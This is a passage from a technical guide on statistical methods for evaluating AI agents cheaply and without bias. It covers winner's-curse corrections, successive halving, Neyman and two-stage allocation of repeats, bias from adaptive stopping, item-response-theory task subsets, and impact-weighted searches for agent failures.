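
The conclusion fits Nguyen's variants, which seem to have differed very little. In the first screen, each of the five variants solved 22 to 25 runs, a range of 3. Noise alone would produce a range of about 4.7 among five identical variants, so the results give no sign that Nguyen's variants differed.

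The team can't treat the measured lead as the size of the gain, but a screen of this size can still help it choose a variant. If one of five variants were truly 5 points better than the other four, it would come first about 86% of the time on these tasks. If it were truly 2 points better, it would come first about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

If the arms' true scores and measurement errors are both roughly normal, the leader's true advantage over the average arm is expected to be V/(V + s²) times its measured advantage, where V is the variance of the arms' true scores and s² is the variance of one arm's measurement error. When the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2.1 points and the true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the factor is 0.18, and a 4-point advantage shrinks to 0.7 points. If the true scores had a standard deviation of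 10 points, as they might for unrelated models, the factor would be 0.96 and the screen would measure the advantage well.

Filtering out broken builds takes far fewer episodes than Nguyen's 96 per arm. In the screening set, the baseline solved five tasks in all six of its runs. A working variant should also pass most of these, so running each one twice would expose a badly broken build in ten episodes, or $18.40 at the leaderboard's average cost. These tasks cannot reveal an improvement, since the baseline already passes them.

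### Reporting the winner's score

The Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) tests models on routine office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reports that running most of its 35 model configurations eight times on 570 items was too slow and expensive. It recommends that companies choosing a model use two stages. Every model gets three smaller runs, then the best two or three get nine more, and the company computes their final scores from all twelve.

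Running 35 models three times each, then three finalists nine more times each, takes 132 runs instead of 420, or 69% fewer. But pooling the runs from both stages biases the finalists' scores. The finalists were chosen partly because their first three runs went well, and those runs make up a quarter of the final score, so a quarter of the first stage's selection bias remains. Choosing the winner among the finalists on the same pooled scores adds more bias.

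This bias is small for KAMI. The standard deviation between its runs was typically 1.3 points, and would be about 1.6 for the smaller runs that Roig recommends. If scores were averaged over three of these smaller runs, the top score among ten equally good models would be about 1.4 points too high, and pooling would reduce this error to about 0.35 points. Scores in the study ranged from 10.5% to 88.8%, so such an error would rarely change which model is chosen.

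The error matters more when the screen is a larger share of the data and the arms are close. If Nguyen had pooled the screen and the confirmation of the prompt change, the change would have had 87 solved runs out of 384 and the baseline 82 out of 384, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. The new tasks alone showed a loss of 0.35 points.

Whether to pool depends on what the team wants from the data. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities in experiments where a company deploys the best of several options:

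- regret, the true score of the best arm minus the true score of the chosen arm
- the selective winner's curse, the chosen arm's measured score minus its true score
- the global winner's curse, the chosen arm's measured score minus the true score of the best arm

The selective curse minus the global curse equals the regret. Regret depends only on which arm the team picks, and in simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the arm with the highest average across all the data gave the lowest regret. So a company following Roig's advice can reasonably use all twelve runs to choose a model. To report how good that model is, it should leave out the first three runs, which raises the standard error by about 15%. If two or three finalists were close, the company should also run the winner again, because it used the nine later runs to help choose the winner.

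Corrections can reduce the bias without a new run. In cross-fitting, the team picks the winner on one part of the data, scores it on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the two scores. Berman and colleagues found this best for removing the bias when the arms were equal or differed moderately, but they recommend the uncorrected score when differences are large, at a Cohen's d of 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes, so for success rates near 50%, 0.8 means a gap of about 40 percentage points. Most agent variants differ by much less. Berman and colleagues also warn that corrections add variance, which can leave a team unable to tell whether the winner beats its current system.

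*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN for prompts and programs that a team has tuned on benchmark items. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and runs them on items not used in tuning. SIREN then repeatedly splits these items into two parts. For each split, it weights the candidates by their scores on one part and takes the weighted average of their scores on the other. The final estimate is the mean of these averages over all splits. A bootstrap that randomly reweights the items gives a confidence interval that accounts for noise in both the selection and the scores. In tests on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change whether the tuned version appeared better than the default.

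The weights in the paper's main experiments barely favor better candidates. Candidates scoring 50% and 55% would get weights of 49% and 51%, so the estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. A team that will deploy only the winner needs weights that favor the best candidate more strongly. Lowering the smoothing parameter from 1 to 0.01 would give the better candidate in this example over 99% of the weight. But the theory behind the intervals requires smooth selection, so the intervals may be less accurate at that setting.

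SIREN also requires results for the whole shortlist on the new tasks. With five candidates and 200 tasks, one repeat each, that takes 1,000 episodes. Running only the chosen candidate and the baseline takes 400, which is usually the better choice when episodes are expensive.

### Choosing an agent with a fixed budget

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) replayed results from the Princeton leaderboard to test several strategies for choosing an agent. The main dataset has 34 runs of model and scaffold combinations on 48 SWE-bench tasks. Buying all 1,632 results would cost $5,400. Each strategy bought some of them at their recorded cost, then picked the most accurate agent whose running cost seemed to be below a cap.

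They adapted successive halving to agents with different prices by giving each surviving agent the same dollar budget per round, rather than the same number of episodes. They aimed to choose, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one.

| Strategy | Spending needed to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Successive halving | $354 |
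| Buying single results by estimated accuracy and cost | $379 |
| Concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty | $655 |
| Running all agents on random tasks | $756 |
| Predicting good agents from their features | $942 |

Successive halving needed 6.55% of the full cost. It was also cheapest on five of the other six benchmarks and tied on the last.

However, the target is easy to meet because 48 tasks leave many agents statistically tied. At the average price, $354 buys about 107 episodes, or three per agent, and that can be enough. Splitting the money equally among agents buys more episodes for the cheaper ones. One agent that counts as a correct choice under the highest cost cap scored 14.6 points below the leader. On SciCode, no pair of agents was distinguishable, so any affordable agent counted as correct.

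With a quarter of the full budget, about $1,350, successive halving picked the agent with the highest recorded score 60.5% of the time and lost 1.4 points of accuracy on average. The highest recorded score is itself a doubtful standard, because choosing the top score among 34 agents introduces selection bias.

The replay also made the cost of each episode available to a strategy before the episode was run. When Srinivasan and Menzies withheld the cost until afterward, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks. At a 10% budget on SWE-bench it always overspent, but only by an average of $3.04 on a budget of $540. A more serious problem is that their version could eliminate an agent without testing it when money was tight, which probably hurts expensive agents most. A team can avoid this by giving every agent a minimum number of episodes before eliminating any.

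### Screening with shorter runs or a smaller model

Running fewer episodes makes a screen noisier. Making each episode cheaper, by lowering its limit or using a smaller model, can also change which arm is best.

*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) compared twelve ways of training a language model in stages that grew from minutes to 12 hours. The leader after 10 minutes finished last of the three that reached the final stage. The eventual winner was fourth at 10 minutes, so a rule that promoted the top three would have dropped it. The winner advanced because Chavarro Polania had reserved places in advance for certain reference set-ups. The whole study used 169 GPU-hours, while running the final test on all nine candidates from the 10-minute stage would have taken 432. Later stages used new random seeds, so longer training may not be the only reason the order changed.

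Screening agents at a low token limit carries a similar risk, because it favours arms that finish quickly. An arm that explores more before it edits could score poorly in the screen and still score best at the full limit.

Screening on a small model is especially likely to mislead when the change works around one of that model's weaknesses. Roig studied where models failed on database questions, then added hints and gave a confusing column a clearer name. On a simple question, this raised the average from 19.6 to 29.3 correct answers out of 30. Qwen3 4B, one of the weakest models, went from about 1 to 26. On a harder question, similar help raised the average across all models from 5.8 to 7.3, but the benchmark's strongest model, Qwen3 235B Instruct, fell from 72% to 56% in one set of runs and from 68% to 59% in another. Roig found that the hints led it to capitalise values that it had previously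 copied correctly from the question. They also stopped it from checking the data, although it had done so in only 3% of attempts. A team that judged the hints by the average score across many models would have adopted a change that made the strongest model worse.

The scaffold switch in the previous section, which helped Qwen3-32B but hurt Devstral-2, was an even larger reversal.

Other changes can help only the stronger model. Nguyen's small model hit the time limit in only 0.3% of its runs, so a change that saved time could prevent failure in at most that share. Screening on that model would almost certainly miss the change's value to the 31B model, which ran out of time far more often. The same applies to a tool that only a capable model can use, or a planning step that helps only on tasks the small model never solves.

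A small-model screen is most likely to rank changes correctly when the small model and the frontier model fail for the same reason and can both use the fix, such as a clearer error message from a tool that confuses them both. The team can check this by reading some failed episodes from each model. They can also test the screen on a few changes whose effects on the frontier model are already known, to see whether it ranks them correctly.

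Without such evidence, the small model should only remove arms that crash or submit nothing, and the first screen for quality should use the frontier model. Running ten changed arms and a baseline once on each of 20 tasks costs about $405 at the leaderboard's average cost. A screen of this size is too small to rank close variants, but it would usually detect a change as harmful as the scaffold switch was for Devstral-2.

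## Spending repeats where outcomes are uncertain

The designs so far give every task in a stage the same number of repeats. This wastes money, because an agent that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it a tenth time. The 83 tasks that Nguyen's unchanged agent never solved took up 664 of its 1,024 episodes. Two modified agents then ran another 664 episodes between them on the same tasks and passed 10. At the Princeton leaderboard's average of $1.84 per episode, those 1,328 episodes would cost about $2,400. The first few episodes on each task were useful because they showed that the task was hard. Running most of the rest on the other 45 tasks would have reduced the noise more.

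### Neyman allocation

Suppose one arm runs n_i times on task i. Each episode on that task has variance σ_i² = p_i(1 − p_i), and the benchmark score is the average of the N task averages. For the same-task question, the variance of the score is

**(1/N²) × Σ σ_i²/n_i**

Adding an episode to a task that already has n reduces its term by σ_i²/(n(n + 1)), or roughly σ_i²/n². If this reduction were larger on one task than on another, the team could improve the score's precision by moving an episode to the first task. In the best plan the reductions are therefore equal, which means that n_i is proportional to σ_i. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. Compared with equal repeats and the same total number of episodes, it multiplies the variance by

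**(Σ σ_i)² / (N × Σ σ_i²)**

For example, suppose a benchmark has four tasks with a success probability of 0.5 and six with 0.02. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so the ratio is 2.84² / (10 × 1.1176) = 0.72. With 100 episodes, each uncertain task gets 17 or 18 repeats and each of the others gets 5. Equal repeats would require 139 episodes for the same precision.

The team still has to average within each task and then across tasks. Dividing all passes by all episodes would give an expected score of about 36% in this example, rather than the true 21.2%, because 70 of the 100 episodes come from the four easier tasks.

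Allocating repeats by uncertainty helps almost entirely by reducing repeats on tasks the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A task with a success probability of 0.2 or 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.4, so it should get 80% as many repeats as a task with a probability of 0.5. If every task in a benchmark has a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, giving them all the same number of repeats is close to the best plan.

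### When uncertain tasks cost more

Tasks that an agent sometimes passes may also be long ones. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the rule for unequal costs. If an episode on task i costs c_i, the best plan equalizes the reduction in variance per dollar, so

**n_i is proportional to σ_i / √c_i**

A task that costs four times as much per episode gets half as many repeats.

Differences in cost between tasks can remove most of the benefit. If the four uncertain tasks in the example cost $4 per episode and the other six cost $1, the cost-weighted rule lowers the variance by only 5% compared with equal repeats on the same budget. Neyman allocation, which ignores cost, would raise the variance by 2%. If the uncertain tasks cost $1 and the others cost $4, the cost-weighted rule lowers the variance by 57%. That could happen when an agent keeps working on a hopeless task until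 it hits a limit, and Bai and colleagues found that tasks every model failed used more tokens than tasks every model solved. A pilot should therefore record the cost of each episode along with its result.

### False certainty after a small pilot

The formulas require σ_i for every task, which the team doesn't know in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring AI capability, proposes that the team first query the model a few times on each question and calculate the standard deviation of the results, then divide the remaining queries among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations.

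This procedure has a serious weakness with pass/fail outcomes. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail four pilot episodes in a row 66% of the time. The measured standard deviation is then zero, so the task gets no more repeats even though its outcome varies.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated this problem by estimating a classifier's error rate. The inputs fell into five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, and a program set how many inputs to label in each group. The two-step rule had a mean squared error between 4 and 38 times that of an oracle, which allocates labels using the true variances. Equal allocation had at most 1.5 times the oracle's error. On real internet comments, a version that updated its estimates after every label put 1,506 of 2,000 labels into the 20% of comments on which the classifier was least confident, while the oracle put 703 there. The updating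 version's error was 34 times the oracle's, because the groups it undersampled kept their poor early estimates however large the labeling budget grew.

The paper's method, TS-Neyman, avoids this by treating each variance as uncertain. Before each label, it draws a plausible variance at random for every group and picks the group where a label would help most under those draws. Groups with few labels have a wide range of plausible variances, so it still chooses them from time to time. On the internet comments, its error stayed within 8% of the oracle's.

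A similar problem arises when a team divides episodes between two arms in proportion to their estimated standard deviations. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculate that with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 observations, an equal split is better unless one arm's standard deviation is more than 1.43 times the other's. The standard deviations of an arm that passes 50% of the time and one that passes 20% of the time differ by a factor of only 1.25. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, show that a two-stage plan can, however, beat an equal split with modest samples, but their result also requires variances that differ and a pilot large enough to measure them. Variances often differ enough between tasks, since an agent may pass one task half the time and always fail the next, but they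 usually don't between two arms with similar scores.

### How adaptive repeats bias a score

Letting early results decide the number of repeats can also make the score wrong on average. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.5. The team stops after one episode if the agent fails and runs a second if it succeeds.

| Outcome | Probability | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.50 | 0 |
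| Pass, then fail | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pass, then pass | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.375, although each episode had a 0.5 chance of passing. After an unlucky start the average stays low because no more episodes follow, but after a lucky start further episodes tend to bring it back towards 0.5. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that averages are biased downwards in this way under many common rules that favour whichever option has done best so far.

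If the true pass rate is 50%, the opposite rule, which stops after a pass and tries again after a failure, gives an expected average of 62.5%. Replacing every failed episode with a rerun raises it to 75%. Teams can do this by accident when they rerun failures in case the server was at fault. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that giving more samples to arms that look good biases their averages down, while stopping at a favourable moment or reporting the arm with the highest average biases the result up. A study that does several of these things can be biased in either direction.

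### The two-stage method

Shen and colleagues designed a method that deals with both false certainty and bias. It has five steps.

1. Before any data exist, the team fixes the total budget, the number of pilot repeats per task, k₀, and a weight w between 0 and 1. For 100 tasks and an average of eight repeats, k₀ is 4 and w is 0.48.
2. The arm runs k₀ times on every task. Let S_i be the number of passes on task i.
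3. A statistical model estimates the variance on each task from that task's results and from the pilot as a whole.
4. A program divides the remaining episodes between tasks, giving each task at least one.
5. The arm runs these new episodes. The final score is w times the pilot score plus (1 − w) times the score from the new episodes alone.

The third step uses the beta distribution from the section on cheap models, with average success rate m, between-task share d and κ = (1 − d)/d. For given values of m and d, the expected variance on task i after the pilot is

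**(mκ + S_i) × ((1 − m)κ + k₀ − S_i) / ((κ + k₀)(κ + k₀ + 1))**

The effect is the same as adding mκ imaginary passes and (1 − m)κ imaginary failures to each task's record, so the estimate is never zero. The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates m and d from all the tasks together. Shen and colleagues first assume that every value of m and d is equally likely, then average the formula over the values that fit the pilot data.

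Suppose the pilot indicates a success rate of 20% and a d of 0.6. A task with no passes in four episodes then has an expected variance of 0.023, compared with 0.204 for a task with two passes. Since new episodes are allocated in proportion to the square root of the variance, the task with no passes should get about a third as many as the task with two, and a task with four passes should get nearly two thirds as many. The two-step rule would treat four failures and four passes alike, but on a benchmark where the agent almost always fails most tasks, four failures are stronger evidence than four passes that a task's outcome is nearly certain.

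The fourth step has a simple exact solution. Every task starts with one new episode. The program then assigns each remaining episode to the task with the largest v/(L(L + 1)), where v is the task's expected variance and L is its number of new episodes so far. In the example, the task with two passes reaches four new episodes before the task with no passes gets its second. Because each extra episode on a task helps less than the one before, always taking the largest gain produces the best whole-number plan.

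The last step keeps the score unbiased. The pilot affects how many new episodes a task gets but not how they turn out, so their average is unbiased whatever the allocation. Combining two unbiased scores with a weight fixed in advance gives another unbiased score. If the pilot scores 42% and has a weight of 0.48, and the new episodes score 45%, the final score is 43.6%.

Pooling all the episodes on each task is simpler, but it reintroduces the bias. Suppose a task has a success probability of 80% and the team runs a pilot of two episodes. If the two outcomes agree, the team runs one more episode, and if they disagree, it runs four more. The expected pooled average is then 83.2%. For a task with a success probability of 20%, the same rule gives 16.8%. Pooling therefore tends to exaggerate the gap between a strong arm and a weak one.

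### What the method saved

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 18 groups of questions and six Qwen models. They treated the pass rates from their 1,024 responses per question as the true rates and simulated evaluations with smaller budgets. They excluded Qwen2.5-3B on the biology questions, where its results never varied, leaving 107 combinations of model and question group. The table gives the average variance as a percentage of the variance with equal repeats. The pilot sizes and weights are those for 100 questions.

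| Repeats per question | Pilot repeats | Pilot weight | Two-stage method | Two-step rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.48 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 6 | 0.35 | 80.1% | 92.6% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 10 | 0.28 | 73.0% | 91.9% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 16 | 0.22 | 66.4% | 91.5% | 39.3% |

The method reduced variance by 12.8% at 8 repeats and 33.6% at 64, while the oracle reduced it by about 60% throughout. At 8 repeats, the pilot uses half the budget but collects only four responses per question, too few to show reliably where the rest should go. The two-step rule did much worse, even though Shen and colleagues tuned it on the same data they tested it on. Most of the improvement over that rule came from avoiding zero estimates. A version that did this without pooling information across questions came within 2.4 percentage points of the full method at 8 repeats and within 0.6 at 64.

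Error bars shrink more slowly than variance. For Qwen3.5-4B on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, running each problem 32 times gives a margin of error of ±1.85 points. The two-stage method would reduce this to about ±1.70.

It did worse than equal repeats in one of the 107 combinations, where 96 of the 100 questions had success probabilities below 0.2 or above 0.8. The variance there was 2.4% higher at 16 repeats and 0.4% higher at 32. An oracle allocation, based on the true success probabilities, would have lowered the variance by 23%, but the pilot was too short to show which of the near-certain questions were slightly less certain than the others.

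The method also uses slightly more computation for the same number of responses, because it sends more episodes to uncertain questions and the models wrote longer answers to those. The increase was 2.0% at 8 repeats and 5.6% at 64. The method doesn't yet take computation into account.

### Starting the second stage before the pilot ends

The team can't settle the allocation until every pilot episode has finished, so machines may sit idle while the last few run. In tests by Shen and colleagues, this wait made an evaluation with 8 repeats take 34% longer than it would with equal repeats. Their asynchronous version uses the idle machines to start second-stage episodes that will probably be needed, based on the pilot results so far. When the pilot ends, it calculates the final allocation, keeps the episodes that fit it and discards the others. This cut the extra time to 11%, and the discarded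 episodes wasted about 2% of the computation used in an ordinary evaluation.

The program must not choose which episodes to keep by when they finish. Suppose an agent passes half the time and its passes always finish sooner than its failures. If the program starts two episodes and keeps whichever ends first, it records a pass unless both fail, so the score is 75%. This practice would lower the score of an agent that fails quickly, as Nguyen's small model often did. Shen and colleagues avoid this by numbering each task's episodes before they start. If the final allocation gives a task three new episodes, the program uses numbers one, two and three, even if number four finished first.

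Equal repeats need more episodes to match the precision of adaptive allocation, so the fair comparison is with a larger equal-repeats evaluation. At 8 repeats, even the asynchronous version was slower than this larger evaluation. At 16, it took 3% longer than the original equal-repeats evaluation, while the larger one took 14% longer. At 64, the figures were 7% and 43%. These timings exclude grading, which can take minutes per episode for coding agents. A team that pays by the token and has no deadline can wait for the pilot to finish and avoid paying for discarded episodes.

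### From questions to agents

Shen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice science, general exam questions and code generation, with the model writing a single response each time. Nobody appears to have tested it on agents that take many turns, so the savings in the table are at best a guide for agent evaluations.

If success probabilities follow a beta distribution, the values of m and d that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for GPT-5 imply that an oracle would reduce run-to-run variance by about 50% on GAIA and 36% on FRAMES, both agent benchmarks, compared with an average of 60% on Shen and colleagues' questions. Anyone with the 64 runs per question that Mustahsan and colleagues recorded could test the two-stage method directly by replaying it on them, without running another episode.

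Agent studies also tend to use few repeats. The smallest budget that Shen and colleagues tested was 8 repeats per task, whereas the earlier power calculations gave 4 or 5. With only 4 or 5, the pilot would use most of the budget and the saving would probably be under 10%. The method also assumes that episodes are independent, which is false if a server outage affects many of them at once.

Another option is to use a cheap model to find the uncertain tasks. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) tests a version of this idea for choosing which questions experts should label. Its method groups questions by how much a small model's answers vary in meaning, then draws more questions from the groups where they vary most. On an exam benchmark, it needed 144 labels to match the precision of 200 randomly chosen ones, and it saved between 15% and 28% of labels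 across benchmarks. If the small model is a poor guide to uncertainty, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because the method chooses questions at random within each group. However, the small model and the evaluated model in the exam test were the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. With a wider gap between the models, the floor effect would make the small model a much poorer guide.

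### The best allocation depends on the goal

Neyman allocation minimizes the error in one average. Other goals require different allocations. The next table compares allocations for three tasks with different success probabilities, showing how many repeats each task should get relative to the task with a 50% success probability.

| Goal | Task at 2% | Task at 50% | Task at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
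| Average success rate | 0.28 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Equally precise score for every task | 0.08 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pass^5 | almost none | 1 | 6.3 |
| Finding as many failures as possible | almost all | few | few |

A small change in p changes p⁵ by about 5p⁴ times as much, which explains the pass^5 row. A task with a true pass rate of 85% has a 44% chance of passing five times in a row, compared with 77% for a task with a true rate of 95%. A company that cares about consistency should therefore use its repeats on the tasks its agent usually passes.

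To compare two arms, the team gives each combination of arm and task repeats in proportion to its own σ_i/√c_i. A task that one arm always passes and the other always fails needs few repeats, even though it contributes the most to the difference between the arms. The team can apply the two-stage method to each arm separately and subtract one score from the other.

The benefit is smaller for the new-task question because repeats don't reduce the effect variance τ². In the 200-task example from the section on cheap models, with σ² = 0.10, τ² = 0.01 and eight repeats, a 12.8% cut in run-to-run variance lowers the total variance by 9%. If τ² is 0.03, the reduction is 6%.

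The best plan for deciding whether to accept a model update can also differ from Neyman allocation. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies tests that build up evidence one labelled answer at a time, as a gambler builds up winnings. Neyman allocation can give too few labels to the prompts that limit how large a bet the test can safely make, so the test may take longer to reach a decision.

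**Finding the best arm.** Episodes should go to the arms that could still be the best, as in successive halving, and the precision of the other arms' scores doesn't matter. Lin and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a company experiments on real customers and every trial of a worse arm does some harm. They propose rules that balance this harm against the precision of each arm's score. In a sandbox, trying a worse arm costs only the price of the episode.

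Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, has a similar allocation problem. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts the model's success probability p on each training prompt and chooses the number of attempts accordingly. Its formulas also contain p(1 − p), but there it measures noise in the gradient, the signal that tells the training program how to adjust the model. Training can skip a prompt that the model always fails because it produces no signal, but an evaluation has to include such a task because the failure is part of the score. Savings reported for training therefore don't carry over to evaluation.

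### Allocating episodes to find failures

A team preparing to deploy an agent may care more about finding serious mistakes than about its average score. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this goal with 824 recorded episodes of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench. They gave each scenario an impact score for the damage a failure could do: 5 for an irreversible action, 4 for a change with a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for looking up information.

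Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's method keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. At each step, it draws a rate from every distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. For scenarios it hasn't run yet, a simple statistical model provides a starting estimate based on features such as whether the task involves a payment. They tested the method by replaying the recorded episodes in 30 random orders. The table shows the impact-weighted failures found, as a percentage of what an oracle with access to every recorded outcome could find.

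| Method | 50 episodes | 300 episodes | 700 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Random draws × impact | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| The same, with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 episodes, the full method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that the oracle could find, compared with 25% for equal allocation. Much of the gain came from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed, which took 34% of the episodes under equal allocation but 3% under the full method. Some of these scenarios may be tasks that the τ-bench grader passes whenever the agent changes nothing. The scenario features helped only with budgets of 100 episodes or fewer. By 700 episodes, the full method's advantage over equal allocation had shrunk because the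 recorded failures were running out.

The full method's 3.5-fold advantage over equal allocation came partly from finding about twice as many failures and partly from choosing scenarios with higher impact scores. We estimate from the reported costs that it found about 44 failures in 50 episodes, compared with about 22 for equal allocation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also report five times as many impact-weighted failures per dollar, but their costs include only the simulated customer, not the agent.

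Every failure counts, even when the same scenario has failed before. Once the method finds a high-impact scenario that always fails, it can keep scoring well by rerunning it, although a developer learns little from repeats of the same mistake. A team looking for different kinds of failure could lower a scenario's impact score each time it fails in a way already seen. This would probably reduce the method's measured advantage, but nobody has tested it on these data.

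Episodes from such a search can't be used to estimate an average success rate, because the search selects scenarios for their failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against reading a lack of episodes as a sign of safety. Two episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of observations for every group that matters. A team that needs both a score and a list of failures should split its budget between a planned evaluation of every task and the search.

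## Running fewer tasks, shorter episodes and stopping early

The adaptive designs in the previous section still run every task at least once and let every episode finish. A team can save more by leaving out tasks, by halting episodes whose outcome already looks certain, or by ending the study once the answer is clear. Each of these can distort the result in a different way.

### Choosing which tasks to keep

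Exam designers use item response theory (IRT) to compare candidates who answered different questions. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the agent passes the task with probability

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))**

An agent passes a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 5% of the time when the difficulty is 3 units higher. After estimating the difficulties from past results, evaluators can estimate a new agent's ability, θ, from its results on a few tasks and use the formula to predict its results on the rest.

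One episode gives p(1 − p) units of information about θ, where p is the agent's probability of passing the task. That is 0.25 for a task the agent passes half the time and 0.0475 for one it passes 5% of the time, so one episode on the first task gives as much information as between five and six on the second. Richer versions of the model also give each task a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones.

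Ndzomga uses this idea without fitting a model, through a mid-range filter that keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed in 30% to 70% of their attempts. This example shows what the filter does to a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Weaker agent passes | Stronger agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 95% | 98% |
| Middling | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| Hard | 30 | 5% | 10% |
| All | 100 | 54.5% | 63.2% |

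With one episode per task, the expected gap between the agents on the full benchmark is 8.7 points, or 1.9 times the standard error from run-to-run noise. On the 30 middling tasks alone, it is 20 points, or 1.6 times the standard error. Running only those tasks cuts 70% of the episodes and keeps most of the team's ability to tell the agents apart. But the stronger agent's score rises from 63% to 70% and the gap more than doubles, so a team that would switch agents only for a 10-point gain on the full benchmark can't apply the same threshold to the filtered one.

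### How well small task sets preserve rankings

Ndzomga tested the filter on eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The program always chose the tasks without using the results of the agents it would then rank. Ndzomga measured the rank correlation between the order of agents on the subset and their order on the full benchmark. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

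The filter was usable on seven of the benchmarks, where it cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. For agents from scaffolds absent from the selection data, the rank correlation averaged 0.93. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. With the best selection method for each benchmark, they explained 90% of the variation in scores when a single agent was new, but 65% when the whole scaffold was new. On Online Mind2Web, predictions for a new scaffold were less accurate than giving every agent the average score.

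Random samples of the same size often did nearly as well. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with results from 101 agents, the filter and the average random sample both reached a correlation of 0.98. The filter had a larger advantage on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.90 compared with 0.78. The filter also avoids unlucky draws, the worst of which gave a correlation of 0.54 on Online Mind2Web.

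Part of the agreement is automatic, because the subset's results also count towards the full score. Even if every agent were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, scores on a random half of the tasks would correlate at about 0.7 with the full scores. Ndzomga advises choosing new tasks when the correlation falls below 0.75, which is a low threshold because it is only slightly above 0.7.

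According to Ndzomga, the filter needs existing full results from at least five to ten agents, and from about fifteen for stable selection. A team that had to buy ten full runs of the 50-task SWE-bench subset, at the median price of $163 each, would need about 17 later runs, each saving about $95, to recover the cost. The filter also failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the band.

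A filtered benchmark can't show that a new agent solves tasks no earlier agent could, or that an update has broken tasks every earlier version passed. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in capability.

### A production agent and a computer-use benchmark

In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test it repeatedly on 519 questions, and each full run takes about three hours. Using 574 recorded runs from 52 days, She and Lin fitted their methods on the earlier half and tested them on the later half.

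The fixed set is built by sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into equal bands and taking one question from each. The adaptive tests use the answers so far to choose the next question that should provide the most information. They then predict the results on the questions they skipped. The simpler adaptive test assumes a single ability, and the richer one allows for several. Each cell gives the average error in the score, in percentage points, followed by the rank correlation with the full run.

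| Questions run | Random | Fixed set | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 / 0.911 | 2.65 / 0.930 | 2.92 / 0.923 | 1.97 / 0.954 |
| 200 | 1.79 / 0.957 | 1.40 / 0.972 | 1.37 / 0.972 | 1.03 / 0.982 |
| 300 | 1.18 / 0.975 | 0.99 / 0.981 | 0.79 / 0.986 | 0.58 / 0.992 |

The best figure, 0.992, required 300 questions, or 58% of the benchmark, and a random sample of that size reached 0.975. These errors are also small compared with run-to-run noise. If the questions were as noisy as SWE-bench Verified tasks, two full runs of the same agent would differ by about 1.6 points on average.

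The developers adopted the fixed sets, although the richer adaptive test was more accurate. Their software runs questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for answers before choosing the next question. A fixed set also lets them compare results on the same questions from one version to the next.

The fixed set also estimated scores well for other agents. On 299 runs from five other families of agents, 200 questions gave an average error of 1.47 points without refitting. But in one family with 51 runs, 200 questions gave a rank correlation of only 0.51, compared with 0.62 for random samples. This result is more relevant to developers than the pooled correlation of 0.96, because they usually compare versions within one family. She and Lin did not measure how often a reduced set would miss a regression or raise a false alarm.

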